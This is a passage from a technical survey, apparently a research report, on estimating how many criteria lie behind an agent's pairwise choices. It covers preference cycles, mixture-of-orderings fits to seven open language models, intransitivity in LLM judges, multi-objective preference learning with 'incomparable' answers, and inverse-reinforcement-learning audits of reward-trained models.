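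P(A, B) = p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₁p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

For example, if A has a 90 per cent chance of leading on accuracy, the same chance on courtesy, and a 10 per cent chance on brevity, it wins the majority vote 82.8 per cent of the time. Makhijani and Ugander prove that cycles in this model can be of any length and as close to certain as the tester likes. Independent noise around one score can't produce such near-certain cycles, because of the 61.8 per cent limit.

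When there are only three options, the model is too flexible to show how many criteria an agent has. Its three attributes can match any set of choice probabilities among three options as closely as required, including those of an agent with one criterion. Makhijani and Ugander fitted it to simulated choices with the same odds as those of the agent with three noisy estimates. Its average error was 0.03 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.01 with 10,000, but this good fit is not evidence of three criteria.

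Larger sets of options test the model harder, but the model is harder to fit than Bradley–Terry scores. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of scores explains the choices, is concave. It has no separate lower peaks, so a program that keeps climbing will approach the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the log-likelihood can't be concave for any model that allows cycles and bases each choice probability only on the two options' own parameters.

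A short argument shows why. Let f(a, b) be the chance that an option with parameters a beats one with parameters b. Suppose the logarithm of f were concave, and three options formed a cycle:

f(a, b) > 1/2, f(b, c) > 1/2 and f(c, a) > 1/2

Averaging the three pairs of parameters gives the pair (m, m), where m = (a + b + c)/3. Because log f is concave, its value at (m, m) is at least the average of its values at the three pairs, so f(m, m) must exceed 1/2. This is a contradiction, because an option must have an even chance against another with identical parameters, which makes f(m, m) exactly 1/2.

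A program fitting the majority-vote model may therefore stop at a lower peak. That could make a three-attribute model look no better than a one-attribute model and cause a miss. Makhijani and Ugander ran each fit five times and reached almost equally good solutions, which suggests that lower peaks were not a serious problem in their data, but they could be for a new agent.

They also applied the model to 25,000 matches among 35 characters in the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*. The raw win rates contained 476 cyclic triples, but the fitted model predicted only 167. In each of their data sets, a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the options' fitted attributes. They fitted the model with three attributes every time, so the results don't independently establish how many attributes there are.

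### Splitting margins into scores and cycles

The concavity theorem doesn't cover models that add separate parameters for cycles. These models start from a margin for every pair A and B, such as the number of votes for A minus the number for B. The margin of B over A is the same number with the opposite sign.

The models then split the margins into a transitive part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, as Singh and Davidov's test for lack of fit did. Mathematicians call this the Hodge decomposition. When the tester has a margin for every pair, each option's score is the sum of its margins against the others, divided by the number of options. The difference between two options' scores is the transitive part of their margin, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

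For the five-member ensemble, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. The scores are 0 for A, 2/3 for B and −2/3 for C.

| Margin | Votes | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

For the original three members, every margin in the cycle is 1, the scores are all zero, and the cyclic part is 1 for each pair. Copying two of the members changes the size of the cyclic part and adds a transitive part, but the cyclic pattern is still one circle through the three drafts, the only one possible with three options. With N options, there are (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 independent cyclic patterns, so there are 21 for eight options and 1,176 for fifty.

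*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) applies the decomposition to wins and losses by working with log-odds. With so many possible patterns, chance variation could easily look like a cycle, so the method shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. It can also estimate how much of the cyclic part a measured feature of each pair explains. A tester who suspected that courtesy was one of an ensemble's criteria could enter which draft in each pair was more courteous, but the tester would have to think of the criterion first. Okahara and colleagues tried the method on records of dominance among animals, not on choices by an agent with known criteria.

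Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, try to describe the cyclic part with as few three-option cycles as possible, adding them one at a time. With enough data and under certain conditions, their method recovers the cycles that generated the margins. The description isn't always unique, since two different sets of four cycles can produce the same margins among six options, but Singh and Davidov expect this to be rare in practice.

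Even when the building blocks are counted correctly, their number can differ from the number of criteria. Suppose the accuracy, brevity and courtesy models also judge drafts D, E and F, and all three rank these below A, B and C. The accuracy model ranks them D, E, F; the brevity model E, F, D; and the courtesy model F, D, E. The ensemble's choices now contain two separate cycles, one through A, B and C and one through D, E and F. The cyclic part therefore consists of two building blocks, although the ensemble still has three criteria.

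### Two-dimensional trade-offs

Strang, SeWell and colleagues (2022), in *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, describe cyclic margins geometrically. They place each option on a plane, giving it two coordinates, and calculate the margin of x over y as

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

This produces a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each option has an advantage over those on one side of it, as seen from the centre. Strang and colleagues prove that adding up enough of these planes reproduces any table of margins. They call each plane a trade-off, rank the planes by importance, and use the number needed to measure how complex the cyclic competition is.

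Three options never require more than one plane, no matter how many voters produced the margins. Suppose A beats B by p, B beats C by q, and C beats A by r, with all three margins positive. These coordinates reproduce them exactly:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, p), C = (−q/p, −r)

The formula gives p for A over B (1 × p − 0 × 0), q for B over C (0 × (−r) − p × (−q/p)), and r for C over A ((−q/p) × 0 − (−r) × 1). For the original ensemble, p, q and r are all 1, and C is at (−1, −1). Adding the two copies moves C to (−3, −1) and leaves A and B unchanged. An ensemble of 101 different criteria with the same cycle would also fit on one plane.

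Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that the table of vote margins for N options requires at most N/2 planes, rounded down. An ensemble with an odd number of members always requires exactly that many, because every vote margin is odd. If N is even, the determinant of the table is then also odd, so it can't be zero and the table has full rank. If N is odd, the same argument applies after leaving one option out. Eight options therefore require four planes whether the ensemble has one member or twenty-one.

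In practice, testers would count only the planes above a certain size, and the count would depend on the threshold they chose. They could also remove the transitive part before counting. For the six drafts, that leaves two planes, one for each cycle, although the ensemble has three criteria.

The transitive part is worth handling separately because one plane can't represent both a cycle and an option that beats everything in it, as Huang and colleagues prove. If all three reward models preferred a new draft to A, B and C, the full table would need a second plane, although nobody had added a criterion. Huang and colleagues therefore built a reward model for language-model responses that has an ordinary score alongside its planes. They set the number of planes in advance, so that number doesn't measure how many criteria people use.

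The planes may still help with identity recovery. When Strang and colleagues analysed Pokémon battles using only the results, the characters fell into clusters that matched their types, such as fire or water, and the planes showed which types had an advantage over which. A tester could likewise look at which responses lie close together on a plane and guess what separates them. To check the guess, the tester would need new responses that differ on the suspected criterion and as little as possible on anything else.

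## A mixture model tested on simulated choices and applied to seven language models

Chawla and colleagues built a statistical model of an agent that switches between orderings at random, with the same odds for every pair. The model recovers orderings well from simulated choices that fit its assumptions. They then applied it to seven language models, and the estimates ranged from one ordering to nearly five, but there are good reasons not to read those figures as numbers of criteria.

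### Drawing an ordering for each choice

The model supposes that an agent does the following each time it compares two options:

1. It draws one of its orderings, taking ordering k with probability π_k.
2. With probability α_k, it ignores the ordering and tosses a fair coin.
3. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that ordering's scores u_k.

The chance of choosing A over B is therefore

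P(A, B) = sum over k of π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(u_k(A) − u_k(B)))]

The coin is there because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random.

Two orderings are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose an agent never tosses the coin. It draws one ordering 60 per cent of the time, with scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. The other 40 per cent of the time, it draws an ordering with scores of 4, 2 and 0.

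| Choice | First ordering (60%) | Second ordering (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 26.9% | 88.1% | 51.4% |
| B over C | 26.9% | 88.1% | 51.4% |
| C over A | 88.1% | 1.8% | 53.6% |

The two orderings are exact opposites. If the agent always followed the ordering it drew, the first would win every pair by 60 to 40 and there would be no cycle. The cycle comes from the strength of the preferences. The second ordering favours A over B 88 per cent of the time, so its preference for A over C can't be much stronger. The first ordering's preference grows from 73 per cent for neighbouring options to 88 per cent for the extremes, enough to reverse the overall result between A and C.

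This cycle would be hard to detect. Telling 51.4 per cent from an even split takes about 8,250 comparisons of the pair, by the same calculation as for the agent with three noisy estimates. If the agent also chose at random half the time, the margins would halve and the test would need about 33,000 comparisons. The strong-transitivity test wouldn't help, because with only three options it doesn't detect a lopsided cycle like this one.

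More options make the problem easier. With three options, a two-ordering model has seven adjustable numbers (four scores, two coin rates and a weight) but only three choice probabilities to fit. With 50 options, a five-ordering model has 254 adjustable numbers and 1,225 choice probabilities to fit.

Chawla and colleagues allow up to five orderings and use a prior that favours putting most of the weight on a few of them. They then summarise the weights as an effective count:

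effective count = e^(−sum over k of π_k ln π_k)

Five orderings with equal weights give an effective count of 5. Two orderings with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 1.96, and two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. The effective count can fall well below the number of orderings an agent has. It also doesn't measure how different the orderings are, so two nearly identical orderings count as much as two opposite ones.

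### Recovering orderings from simulated choices

A model with this many parameters might fit choices well and still return the wrong orderings, so Chawla and colleagues ran a parameter-recovery study. They simulated agents with 1, 2, 3 or 5 orderings, and varied how similar the orderings were (correlations from 0 to 0.8) and how often the agents chose at random (from never to 90 per cent of the time, on average). They also tried two settings of the prior. With three simulated data sets for each combination, they ran 720 fits.

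For an example agent with a single ordering, the recovered scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the true ones. For another with five orderings, the correlation was 0.95, and most of the error was in the two orderings the agent used least. The fit also underestimated how often that agent chose at random. Across the whole study, recovery failed when an agent had many similar orderings or when its random choices far outnumbered its other choices.

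The first of those failures matters for real systems because separate standards may well agree most of the time. Chawla and colleagues make the same point about ethical systems, which can disagree on particular dilemmas but still recommend the same action in most cases.

The study gives less support for counting orderings than for estimating scores. Chawla and colleagues state that recovery is faithful for up to four orderings and gets worse at five, but they list no setting with four. They compare weights, scores and coin rates, but don't report how often the effective count matched the true number. When the true number is one, the score correlation uses only the ordering with the largest weight, so it would stay at 1.00 even if the fit had added others. The comparison of weights would show the extra orderings, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

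All the simulated choices also came from the model's own equations, which is the best case Wilson and Collins described. The delivery robot shows what can happen when choices come from a different process. Its two criteria produce a perfectly consistent cycle, which no random mixture of orderings can match. The closest fit uses three orderings with equal weights and predicts each choice correctly two times in three. A tester who looked only at the number of orderings would report three criteria instead of two, although the poor fit would be a warning. An ensemble of 101 reward models that voted for the same cycle would also be fitted with three orderings.

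### Four tasks and seven language models

Chawla and colleagues then tested seven open-weight language models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on self-driving cars. The models answered each question repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

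The table shows the effective counts. An asterisk marks fits in which the sampling algorithm did not settle down properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
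| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The 95 per cent intervals around these figures are narrow, running from 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1's 4.89, but they are calculated on the assumption that the agent has at most five orderings and chooses as the model specifies. A count so close to five may mean that the limit was too low. Five of the 28 counts exceed 3.5, a range in which the recovery study either lists no simulations or had its worst results.

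No task or model has a consistently high count. Gemma 4 31B gets 1.00 on moral dilemmas and 3.12 on jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B has a higher count on moral dilemmas than on jokes. If each language model had a fixed set of general-purpose criteria, its counts might be more similar across tasks, although it could use different criteria for different tasks.

The method's most interpretable result came from human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. It gave an effective count of 2.57, based on three orderings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent. The largest favours children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second favours doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status. The third has no clear interpretation. The data almost certainly contain several orderings, because they pool the answers of many people, and the two largest make sense as moral outlooks.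 This is encouraging evidence that the method can recover what the orderings are, but it doesn't show whether the method recovers the right number of them, because the true number is unknown.

Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's orderings match neither of the two main human outlooks. One of the model's orderings spares pregnant women and sacrifices a child in a pushchair. Any label a tester gave such an ordering would be hard to defend.

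Chawla and colleagues also checked whether additional orderings improve predictions. They divided the item pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the win rates in the fifth, repeating this for each group. In most cases, the mixture did as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering, including a version of it with coin tosses. This is good evidence that the choices contain structure that one set of scores misses. It doesn't confirm any particular number of orderings, because they compared one ordering with up to five and didn't test a rival explanation such as noise that differs between options.

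The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues explain this by saying that the fits for jokes and cities are close to a single ordering. Their own counts for cities don't support this, since four of the seven language models have between 2.18 and 4.86 orderings. For at least some of those four, the additional orderings apparently did little to help predict choices not used in the fit.

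### Several orderings of a single fact

The city task comes closest in the study to a test with a known answer, because the question is only about population, a single quantity. Yet OLMo 3 7B gets a count of 4.86 on it, higher than any language model's count for the jokes, where tastes could reasonably differ.

Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities rather than a conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity 13.8 per cent of the time, against 5.7 per cent for the whole task. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

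This makes the language model look much like the agent with three noisy estimates. It applies one standard, but its estimate of Denver's size is sometimes huge and sometimes small. The mixture model cannot represent an unreliable estimate of one city, so it adds another ordering of all 50. If "criterion" means a standard that can disagree with the agent's other standards, the count of 4.86 here is probably a false positive.

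The half-life results suggest that a low count can be equally misleading. Four models have several orderings of the isotopes and three have one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge alternate between several orderings, while those with no knowledge settle on a single uninformative one. If so, a model's count could be low either because it has learned the half-lives or because it has no knowledge of them.

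They conclude that several orderings can reflect either plural values or structured confusion. The fitted model doesn't distinguish between the two. Chawla and colleagues can do so because they know which questions have correct answers, but a tester trying to discover an AI system's values doesn't have that knowledge.

### A count of one where one ordering doesn't fit

The mixture model and the strong-transitivity test also give conflicting results for Gemma 4 31B. The test rejected a single ordering with equal, independent noise on all four tasks, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed, but the mixture model assigns Gemma one ordering on three of them.

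The next table shows the effective count and the excess deficit, the amount by which strong-transitivity violations exceed what one such ordering would produce. Each excess deficit is the median over the eight combinations of wording and order.

| Model and task | Excess deficit | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 0.011 | 3.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, city populations | 0.011 | 1.00 |
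| Gemma 4 31B, half-lives | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, half-lives | 0.019 | 1.99 |

If violations came from a mixture of orderings, larger violations should usually go with higher counts. But Gemma 4 31B has its highest count on one of the tasks with the smallest excess, and OLMo has a count of one even though it has by far the largest excess in the table.

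The violations may come from something a mixture can't represent, such as a standard that changes with the pair on offer. The test may also report false violations when scores are widely spread, because it uses win rates in place of scores. Or the results may differ because the test examined each wording and order separately, while the mixture model used them all together. A count of one means only that adding more orderings of this kind didn't improve the fit enough for them to receive any weight, so the single ordering may still not explain the choices.

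### What win totals leave out

The third problem lies in the likelihood. For each ordered pair i and j, let w_ij be the number of times the agent chose i over j. The likelihood is proportional to

product over all i and j of P(i, j)^w_ij

It uses only the totals, so it can't distinguish agents with the same win rates, and the model's own equations allow such agents. For example, suppose one agent has a single ordering but tosses a coin 20 per cent of the time. Another never tosses a coin, but follows the same ordering 80 per cent of the time and otherwise uses a second "ordering" in which all the scores are equal. The two agents have identical win rates for every pair, but the first has an effective count of 1 and the second has a count of 1.65.

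No amount of data can decide between these descriptions, so the choice depends on the prior. Under one of the recovery study's two prior settings, the expected number of orderings for 10,000 comparisons is one or two before any choices are observed. Under the other, it is about five, though most of those would have little weight.

Recording several choices from the same conversation could provide information that the totals lack. If the agent with two exactly opposite orderings keeps the ordering it has drawn for a whole conversation, it will choose both A over B and B over C in 35 per cent of conversations. An agent with the same win rates that made each choice independently would do so in 26 per cent. If the separate win rates are already known, a tester would need about 160 conversations to detect that difference, compared with about 8,250 comparisons to detect the 51.4 per cent preference.

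Chawla and colleagues asked each question separately, so their data contain no such pairs of choices. Asking several questions together would create another problem, because a language model can see its earlier answers and may stick to them just to be consistent. If an agent had two orderings and drew one anew for each question, its choices would also look independent.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Besides correlated noise, they note that a more flexible formula might absorb influences such as the order of the options. They also say that no independent evidence has validated the orderings they infer, and suggest checking those orderings against the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

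### Cycles in language-model judges

The mixture model offers an explanation for cycles, so it matters how often language models produce them and whether simpler causes could explain them. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models that judge other models' answers. For each of 805 instructions, a judge compared three models' responses in pairs. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

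GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive for 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, depending on which three models it was judging, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 20.9 to 22.9 per cent. Most of these cases involved ties and were not cycles. Xu and colleagues treated an average preference between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent as a tie, so a judge that rated A level with B and B level with C but preferred A to C counted as intransitive. Of the 27 possible patterns of wins, losses and ties, 14 are intransitive and only two of those are cycles. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie category, the rates for both judges fell to between 0.25 and 2.86 per cent.

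Position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second, explains much of the rest. For more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed when the responses swapped places. Averaging the verdicts from the two orders then gave a near tie.

Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause of intransitivity, because GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes intransitive even when all three verdicts stayed the same after the positions were swapped. They attribute this to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", which is very close to the idea that cycles reveal internal criteria. The evidence is thin, because their published counts imply that all three verdicts stayed the same in only two of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 intransitive cases.

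Other studies find cycles at similar or higher rates:

- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of human preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of GPT-4o's judgments, 12.2 per cent of Llama-4's and 15.3 per cent of Gemini-2.5's.
- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found far fewer in choices between investment portfolios, where between 95.7 and 100 per cent of triples were transitive.
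- Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. More capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67). When they excluded models with strong position bias, the correlation weakened slightly for these questions, to −0.60, and for a set of workplace tasks it was only −0.25.

Cycles are most common when the options are close. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest for the three most evenly matched models, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also links judges' inconsistency to small gaps in quality. Competing criteria could explain this, since a minor criterion can decide the choice only when the major ones are nearly level. Random noise and position bias could also explain it, since they too affect close pairs most, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

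Reasoning before answering seems to make preference cycles more common, at least in older models. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how often ten models' choices among five items contained no cycle. On three tasks, the share was between 68 and 97 per cent when the models answered directly, compared with 12 per cent for choices made by coin toss. When the models reasoned step by step first, the share fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. For DeepSeek's model, it fell from 93 to 79 per cent on the task of judging summaries. The paper suggests that the reasoning may introduce different standards into different comparisons. That would be a mixture of criteria, but random variation in the reasoning could also produce more cycles.

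### Whether any mixture could fit

A tester can check whether a mixture is possible before estimating how many orderings it contains. Choosing by Bradley–Terry scores is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random from a suitable distribution, and so is choosing by coin toss. The model used by Chawla and colleagues must therefore satisfy the conditions for a random mixture of transitive rankings, however many orderings it has. One of these conditions is the inequality P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

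*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested those conditions on five commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model chose the worse of two moral violations, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty. The test used seven kinds of violation, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, for a total of 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. Wasson and colleagues read the choice probabilities directly from each model's output instead of estimating them from repeated answers, so sampling error couldn't produce a cycle.

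Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets, but a mixture of rankings could reproduce the probabilities exactly in only 13. In the other 47, no mixture could, even with hundreds of orderings. Some of these failures may be slight. For example, an agent with probabilities of 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 0.97 for A over C breaks the inequality, since the left side is 1.01, but one ordering describes it almost perfectly. A mixture could still be a useful approximation for such an agent, but the number of orderings would partly reflect an attempt to fit probabilities that don't come from a mixture.

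Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all severities and both orders. Four of the five models now satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the conditions for a mixture. These included Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had failed the mixture conditions in all 12 separate sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

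Averaging can have this effect because it pulls probabilities towards 50 per cent, where the inequality is easier to satisfy. If a model's choices formed a perfect cycle with the options in one order and the opposite cycle with the order reversed, every pair would average 50 per cent. Those averages are consistent with a mixture of rankings, even though the model's choices never came from one.

The fits by Chawla and colleagues also pool choices across four wordings and two orders. Pooling could hide violations, as it did for Gemini, or increase the number of orderings in the fit. A model with one ordering for each wording would look like a mixture of four, even if it used a single criterion and interpreted each wording differently. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording and order would show whether several orderings remain when the question stays the same.

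## Gridworld rewards recovered from comparisons that may be left undecided

The mixture model fitted by Chawla and colleagues uses forced choices, so it has to infer any conflict between criteria from win rates. An agent that may decline to choose gives more direct evidence of conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers a separate reward for each objective from comparisons that may be left undecided. In a small simulated world, the method recovered the known rewards well when there were two, but partly mixed them together when there were three. The researchers specified the number of rewards in both cases.

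### What a forced choice leaves out

Suppose a delivery robot gives speed and safety equal weight. It has no preference between two routes that match on both. It may also have no preference when one route is much faster and the other much safer. If forced to choose, the robot would take each route half the time in both cases, so the win rates wouldn't show whether the routes matched on speed and safety or traded one for the other.

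Drago and colleagues allow four answers: the first option is better, worse, equal or incomparable. "Incomparable" means that the objectives favor different options. Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons usually discard such pairs as errors. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people deferred decisions more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when they were allowed to defer. If language models behave similarly, forcing them to choose may create some of the cycles that testers observe.

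An undecided answer can also come from an ambiguous question or a lack of information, but conflict between objectives is the only cause the model includes. A language model could therefore seem to have competing objectives if it declined to compare Denver's population with another city's because it lacked the figures.

### How the model scores the four answers

The model gives each option a separate utility for each of d objectives. Let δ_i be the first option's utility on objective i minus the second's, and let m be the average of these differences. Each answer gets a score:

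- **Better:** half the sum of the differences, (δ_1 + … + δ_d)/2.
- **Worse:** the same number with the opposite sign.
- **Equal:** a constant, α.
- **Incomparable:** β + γ√((δ_1 − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²), which grows as the differences spread apart.

The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The table uses the settings from the gridworld experiment, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1/2.

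| Lead in speed, safety | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable | Wins if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 1.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 0, 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 50% |
| 4, −4 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 50% |

These formulas suggest a test for more than one objective. With a single objective there is no spread, so "incomparable" is always 0.37 times as common as "equal". The ratio is the same in the first two rows, where speed and safety agree, but rises to 6.2 in the third. If the chooser follows the model, a ratio that varies between pairs therefore indicates more than one objective.

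But the ratio doesn't always indicate a conflict. It would also be 6.2 if one route led by 8 on speed and the two tied on safety. Drago and colleagues note that the spread measures how much the objectives differ in size, not whether they favor different options. They show that with four or more objectives, no value of γ can guarantee both that severe conflicts usually produce "incomparable" and that an option ahead on every objective is more likely to be called "better" than "incomparable".

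### Recovering two rewards, then three

The gridworld has 5 by 5 cells. A path starts in the bottom-left corner and lasts 20 steps. The two-objective version has one reward that gives 1 point for each step in the bottom-right corner and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. The other reward subtracts 0.1 points at each step for every row the path is below the top. The two rewards conflict because a path can't be in the bottom-right corner and the top row at the same time. The three-objective version adds two obstacles and a reward that subtracts 0.5 points for each step next to one of them.

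Drago and colleagues ran each version ten times. In each run, they generated 2,000 paths, drew 5,000 pairs of them and asked a simulated chooser about each pair once. They set aside some comparisons for testing and for deciding when to stop training, which left 3,200 for fitting the rewards. The method received the number of times each path visited each cell and estimated every cell's reward on each objective.

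With two objectives, the average estimates were close to the true rewards. The estimated corner reward was positive only in the corner and almost constant elsewhere, and the estimated top-row reward decreased from the top row to the bottom. With three objectives, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the estimates of the other two rewards, and the estimated top-row reward was also positive in the target corner.

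Drago and colleagues present this as an illustration and show the estimated rewards as maps, without giving an overall error. The simulated chooser drew its answers from the same model that the method fitted, which is the best case for recovery. Before averaging the runs, they matched each estimated reward to the true reward it most resembled, which a tester couldn't do without knowing the true rewards.

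### Why more data can't separate three rewards

Their theory predicts this leakage. The chance of each answer depends only on the sum and the spread of the differences. With two objectives, those two numbers determine the differences, except for which belongs to which objective. With three, different sets of differences can have the same sum and spread. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both add up to 3, and their squared deviations from the average both add up to 6. The model therefore gives each of the four answers the same chance in both cases, although only the second involves a conflict.

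The same ambiguity can affect every comparison at once. Replacing each of the three rewards with two-thirds of the sum of the other two, minus a third of itself, leaves every answer unchanged, but the new "corner" reward counts slightly against reaching the corner. Infinitely many other replacements also leave the answers unchanged. Drago and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the total of the rewards for any number of objectives, but not the individual rewards when there are three or more.

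With two objectives, sufficiently varied comparisons determine the rewards up to a swap of labels and, in the gridworld, a constant added to every cell. The constant has no effect because every path has the same number of steps. This result also requires the right value of γ, which sets how strongly conflict affects the answers. Drago and colleagues gave the method the true value. If they had set γ twice as high, the method could have matched the answers perfectly while mixing the two rewards, with a fitted "corner" reward that was three-quarters corner and one-quarter top row.

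Forced choices reveal even less. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) study a chooser that combines several rewards into a weighted sum. They prove a guarantee for recovering the weights, but the proof assumes that the differences in the separate rewards are known. If the rewards were also unknown, doubling one and halving its weight would leave every choice unchanged.

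### Finding the number of objectives

Drago and colleagues assume that the system's designer knows how many objectives there are. They suggest that a tester without this knowledge could try different numbers and compare how well each predicts comparisons left out of the fit. Too few objectives could then predict badly, but too many need not. Suppose the chooser has two rewards, r_1 and r_2. A model with these three gives exactly the same answers:

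5r_1/6 − r_2/6, 5r_2/6 − r_1/6, (r_1 + r_2)/3

The tester would presumably report the smaller number, which would be correct for this chooser but too low for one that really had the three rewards.

Mathematicians have a related way to count criteria when answers are noise-free. Suppose an agent calls one option better only if it is better on every criterion, and otherwise calls the pair incomparable. Its answers form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) defines a dimension for such an order as the smallest number of utility functions that can represent it. For a finite list of options, this equals the order dimension, the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the pairs the agent decided.

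The chatbot's original drafts A, B and C show how this count can be too low. Each draft beats each of the others on at least one of the three qualities, so a chatbot following this rule would call every pair incomparable. The rankings A, B, C and C, B, A explain that result, giving a count of two for a chatbot with three criteria. These six drafts do reveal all three:

| Draft | Accuracy | Brevity | Courtesy |
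|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 1 |

P and X are incomparable, so at least one ranking must put P above X. For the same reason, at least one must put Q above Y, and at least one must put R above Z. No ranking can do two of these. For example, X is better than Q on everything, and Y is better than P on everything, so every ranking must put X above Q and Y above P. A ranking that also put P above X and Q above Y would have P above X, X above Q, Q above Y and Y above P, which is a cycle. Explaining the answers therefore takes three rankings. No set of fewer than six options can require three.

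Finding the order dimension is NP-hard in general, and so is counting the orderings behind an agent's choices. Even deciding whether three orderings are enough is NP-complete. A tester could still solve small cases like this one, but would need an agent that reliably answered "incomparable" whenever its criteria disagreed.

### Audits of language models that return one reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. Three papers use it to audit language models. Each compares a model's responses before and after reward training and fits a reward that favours the later ones. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) fits a single reward that separates the two sets of responses by a margin. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian inference to estimate a range of plausible rewards. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin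 and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the trained model's response when it is mixed with four from the original model.

In each case the researchers knew the reward used in training, so they could check the result.

| Audit | Known reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Toxicity classifier | Classified 84.2% and 88.5% of sentences correctly, for two model sizes |
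| Bou and colleagues | Toxicity classifier | Preferred the trained model's response in 75.2% and 77.3% of pairs, for two model sizes |
| Bou and colleagues | Helpfulness reward model | Did so in 72.5% and 72.9% of pairs |
| Beigi and colleagues | Five reward models | Agreed with the known reward on 83.8–87.8% of pairs; rank correlations of 0.81–0.89 |

Only the last row compares the inferred scores directly with the known ones. The first row measures accuracy against toxicity labels, so a reward could do well there without matching the training reward closely. Joselowitz and colleagues compared the rankings in a simpler experiment, using sentences that ended in a toxic or harmless adjective, and found a correlation of only 0.40. Their method also produced eight rewards that classified sentences about equally well but gave them noticeably different scores.

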